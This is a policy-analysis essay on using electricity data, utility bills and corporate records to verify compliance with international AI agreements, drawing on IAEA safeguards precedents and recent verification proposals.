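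It is harder to verify that a country's declaration is complete than that it is correct. In 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uncovered a covert weapons program in Iraq, and in 1995 its board reaffirmed that safeguards agreements should be designed to verify both correctness and completeness, according to a timeline from the US Department of Energy (2021). In 2024, 137 countries had a full safeguards agreement plus a protocol that gives inspectors extra information and access. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. In another 61, it could conclude this only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material.

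Corporate energy records are much better evidence that a declaration is correct than that it is complete. A declaration gives the verifier a company, an address and a utility, so it's clear whose records to read, but the verifier has none of these for an undeclared site.

### Checking what a company declared

If Microsoft declared that its Boydton data centers averaged 200 MW in the year to June 2025, a verifier could compare that figure with the 355 MW in Microsoft's own table and with bills from the local utility, which wants payment for every megawatt-hour. To make these records match the false declaration, Microsoft would need to falsify its own report and get the utility to cooperate.

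The records allow only a coarser test of chip counts. Google's are consistent with anything from 2.1 to 4.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A verifier could use them to refute a declaration of 1 million, but not to tell whether the true number was 3 million or 3.6 million, a difference equivalent to six clusters of 100,000 H100s.

A mismatch can also be a sign that a declaration is incomplete. The IAEA contrasts South Africa, which cooperated through a long and eventually successful check of its declaration, with North Korea, whose declaration didn't match inspection data. The agency couldn't determine whether North Korea's initial report was complete. Similarly, unexplained power use at a declared data center could point to undeclared chips.

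### The resolution limit

A large AI cluster can easily go unnoticed in a large company's electricity total. A cluster of 100,000 H100s drawing 130 MW uses 1.14 TWh a year, about 3% of Microsoft's 37.0 TWh. Microsoft gives no location for 21.1 TWh of that total, more than 18 times the cluster's use. Its electricity use grew by 7.2 TWh, or 24%, in one year. Subtracting a cluster of this size would reduce that growth to 20%, and a verifier would have no reason to find either figure strange.

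The table compares the loads of four possible hidden clusters with three of Microsoft's published figures. The loads come from different sources, which account for cooling differently.

| Hidden cluster | Load | Compared with Microsoft's total | Compared with its total in Asia | Compared with Boydton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 130 MW | 3% | 21% | 37% |
| 20,000 H100s | 32 MW | 0.8% | 5% | 9% |
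| 5,000 H100s | 6 MW | 0.1% | 1% | 2% |
| 16 H100s | 26 kW | 0.0006% | 0.004% | 0.007% |

A figure for one site can reveal much smaller clusters than a company total can, but the smaller clusters would be hard to notice even at Boydton. They matter because an agreement might cover them. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^27 operations in two years. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and ban training runs above 10^24 operations. At the chip speed Parshall assumes, 5,000 H100s could reach that limit in three days using about 420 MWh, which is too little for any annual total to reveal.

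Even these percentages are optimistic, because they assume that the company included the hidden cluster in its published total.

Annual totals also arrive too late. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development between two countries, in which the country that is behind secretly keeps working. If it started doing so when the pause began, it would need 12 months to catch up. If both countries had first complied for a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months, because the supply of computing keeps growing. When a data center opens at the start of a reporting year, Google publishes the first annual total that includes it about 18 months later, and Microsoft two years later. By then the country that was behind could already have caught up.

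### What finding nothing is worth

Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that an operator has an undeclared site. It searches every record it can get and finds nothing. The more likely the search was to reveal a site if one existed, the further the verifier should lower its estimate.

If 100 of 1,000 operators in this position have a hidden site, a search with an 80% chance of revealing a site finds 80 of them and misses 20. It also finds nothing at the 900 operators without a hidden site, so 20 of the 920 operators where it finds nothing have one. Finding nothing therefore lowers the probability of a hidden site from 10% to about 2%. A search with only a 5% chance of revealing a site misses 95 of the 100, so finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 9.5% (95 of 995).

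In general, if p is the probability before the search and d is the chance that the search would reveal a site:

probability after finding nothing = p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

A rate of 80% is plausible for a data center of 100 MW or more that a listed company builds in the United States, where lenders, investors, a utility and local officials would all want documents. A rate of 5% is more realistic for a military operator, because few outsiders would require documents from it. Both rates are illustrations, since nobody has measured them. The rate also depends on size, so 5% might be more accurate if the listed company were hiding a 6 MW cluster.

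The search barely changes the verifier's suspicion of the military operator. If that suspicion started at 50%, the search would lower it to 49%, compared with 17% for the listed company.

Searches of corporate records are far from independent, because state ownership can remove several kinds of record at once. Running more searches therefore helps less than it would if they were independent. Even with independent searches, a verifier would need 32 with a 5% chance of success each to match one with an 80% chance.

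A search that misses most hidden sites can still be worth making, because a hit may be strong evidence. Suppose the search detects 5% of hidden sites and raises a false alarm for 0.5% of operators that have none. A hit would then raise the probability that an operator has a hidden site from 10% to 53%. The IAEA had a lead of this kind when it found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran, and it has sought explanations since. For an AI agreement, the lead might be a substation or a turbine permit that doesn't match any declared site. It wouldn't prove a violation, but it could justify an inspection.

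The detection rate also affects whether anyone would risk cheating. Parshall uses a standard result from inspection theory, in which a rational party cheats only if its chance of being caught is below gain ÷ (gain + penalty). At a detection rate of 80%, a penalty worth a quarter of the gain is enough to deter cheating. At 5%, the penalty has to be 19 times the gain. A country that expected a decisive advantage from advanced AI might not believe that any penalty was that large.

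### What verification proposals say about power

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements or their verification. Five include monitoring power consumption to find hidden facilities, but the proposals differ on how much it could achieve.

Wasil and colleagues, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list energy monitoring as a method a country can use without the suspect's consent. The country could obtain grid data through espionage or install devices to measure activity on the grid, then estimate computing from the energy used. They accept that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. A violator could evade them by putting the data center inside a power plant. Amazon's original plan at Susquehanna, though not secret, would have had a similar effect on the grid's records.

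Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful. They compare the 6 MW load of 5,000 H100s to that of about 5,500 American homes, and consider it too small to be a useful sign of a secret data center. The computing that chips do per watt also increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so three years later the same computing capacity would need only about 1.5 MW. They would rather track the chips themselves, starting at the factories needed to make them, of which there are fewer than 20.

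Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give power data a larger role at declared sites, where meters could help check whether the computing an operator reports matches what its machines did. For undeclared sites, they rely more on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. They list financial audits, suppliers' documents and open-source information only as supplements, because each is too narrow or too easy to evade. An operator that forges its accounts still needs accomplices, who might reveal the forgery.

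That is about as close as these proposals come to using corporate records. Koopmanschap and Barten also mention company documents, sales records and building permits as ways to locate facilities. None of the four papers includes sustainability reports, PPAs or rate cases among its main methods.

Koopmanschap and Barten's figures suggest that public records can link more chips to their owners than to specific buildings. They report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. But the facilities it had identified held only about 3 million chips, or 15%. At least 12.7 million chips therefore had a known owner but no identified building.

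The 15% figure understates what a determined search could achieve, because Epoch AI was looking only for very large facilities. It also reflects a search for sites that mostly weren't hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest possible hidden cluster. That limit comes from production and sales figures, and an analyst couldn't have derived it from electricity records.

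### What an agreement could require

An agreement could require some of these records in a form that a verifier could use. It should also state plainly that the verifier may look for undeclared sites. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* describes how some member states challenged the nuclear agency's authority to do this, decades after its first agreements.

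The most useful requirement would be for companies to report metered electricity each month for every data center above a certain size. The verifier could then subtract the declared sites from the company's total. Microsoft now has 2.4 GW of load without a published location, so an additional 130 MW cluster would be hard to notice. If Microsoft had to list every data center, only its offices and labs would remain, at roughly 0.1 GW, and a hidden 130 MW cluster would more than double that remainder. However, the company total would have to come from utility bills, because a company reporting its own total could omit the cluster from both the total and the list of sites.

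Faster meters could also help check what a declared site is doing, which monthly totals can't. Training alternates between computing and communication about once a second, and the power draw rises and falls with it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter outside the operator's control that took at least two readings a second. It detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator hadn't tried to disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute samples, but over a whole day the meter still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, that disguise also required 93–267% more computing to train an equally good model. The researchers haven't tested the method on power data from a real data center, and other work with a similar rhythm can trigger false alarms.

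A register of contracts would help with sites that aren't running yet. Companies would file every power contract and data-center lease above a threshold, with the parent company's name, the address, the contracted demand and the start date. The register would link Laidley and Evest directly to Meta and help prevent double counting of rented capacity. If both the buyer and the seller had to file, hiding a contract would require both to omit it. The verifier could then compare the start dates with satellite images, which the Federation of American Scientists recommends as an independent check on construction.

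The treaty could also give the verifier access to unredacted utility files, such as those on Meta's Louisiana campus. These records already exist, so the verifier would only need permission to read them.

The most serious objection to giving verifiers these records is secrecy, which is why Meta and the NSA have both resisted disclosure. For companies, confidential access is a good answer. Outside experts and lawyers in the Louisiana case can already read the confidential files, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets learned through their work. A treaty could also limit disclosure to what verifiers need, since a monthly total reveals much less than readings taken twice a second.

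That reply is less convincing for military sites. The draft treaty would let sensitive facilities have more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. But according to its notes, militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring at all, and other parties may see special treatment as unfair. If the agreement exempted military data centers, as the European Union's reporting rules do, the verifier would again have to rely on a search with perhaps a 5% chance of success.

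The burden on operators is a weaker objection, at least for large sites. Scher and Thiergart point out that more than 80% of data-center power goes to work other than AI, so a rule covering all data centers would affect many operators who have nothing to do with the agreement. But meter readings take little work. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate, probably too low, of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which would mean at most about 16,000 monthly readings a year. At a threshold of 0.1 MW, the same source gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, or up to 360,000 readings a year.

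Looking for undeclared sites costs more, but may still be affordable in a country that cooperates. Parshall considers a covert training run of 10^26 operations, split among about 130 clusters of 16 chips each, hidden behind the meters of larger American businesses. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years. By comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

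Parshall's calculation depends on inspectors being able to trust the grid data. If a government were hiding the site, the utility bills, contract register and regulatory files would all come from that government. The verifier could insist on installing its own meters, but only at sites it already knew about.
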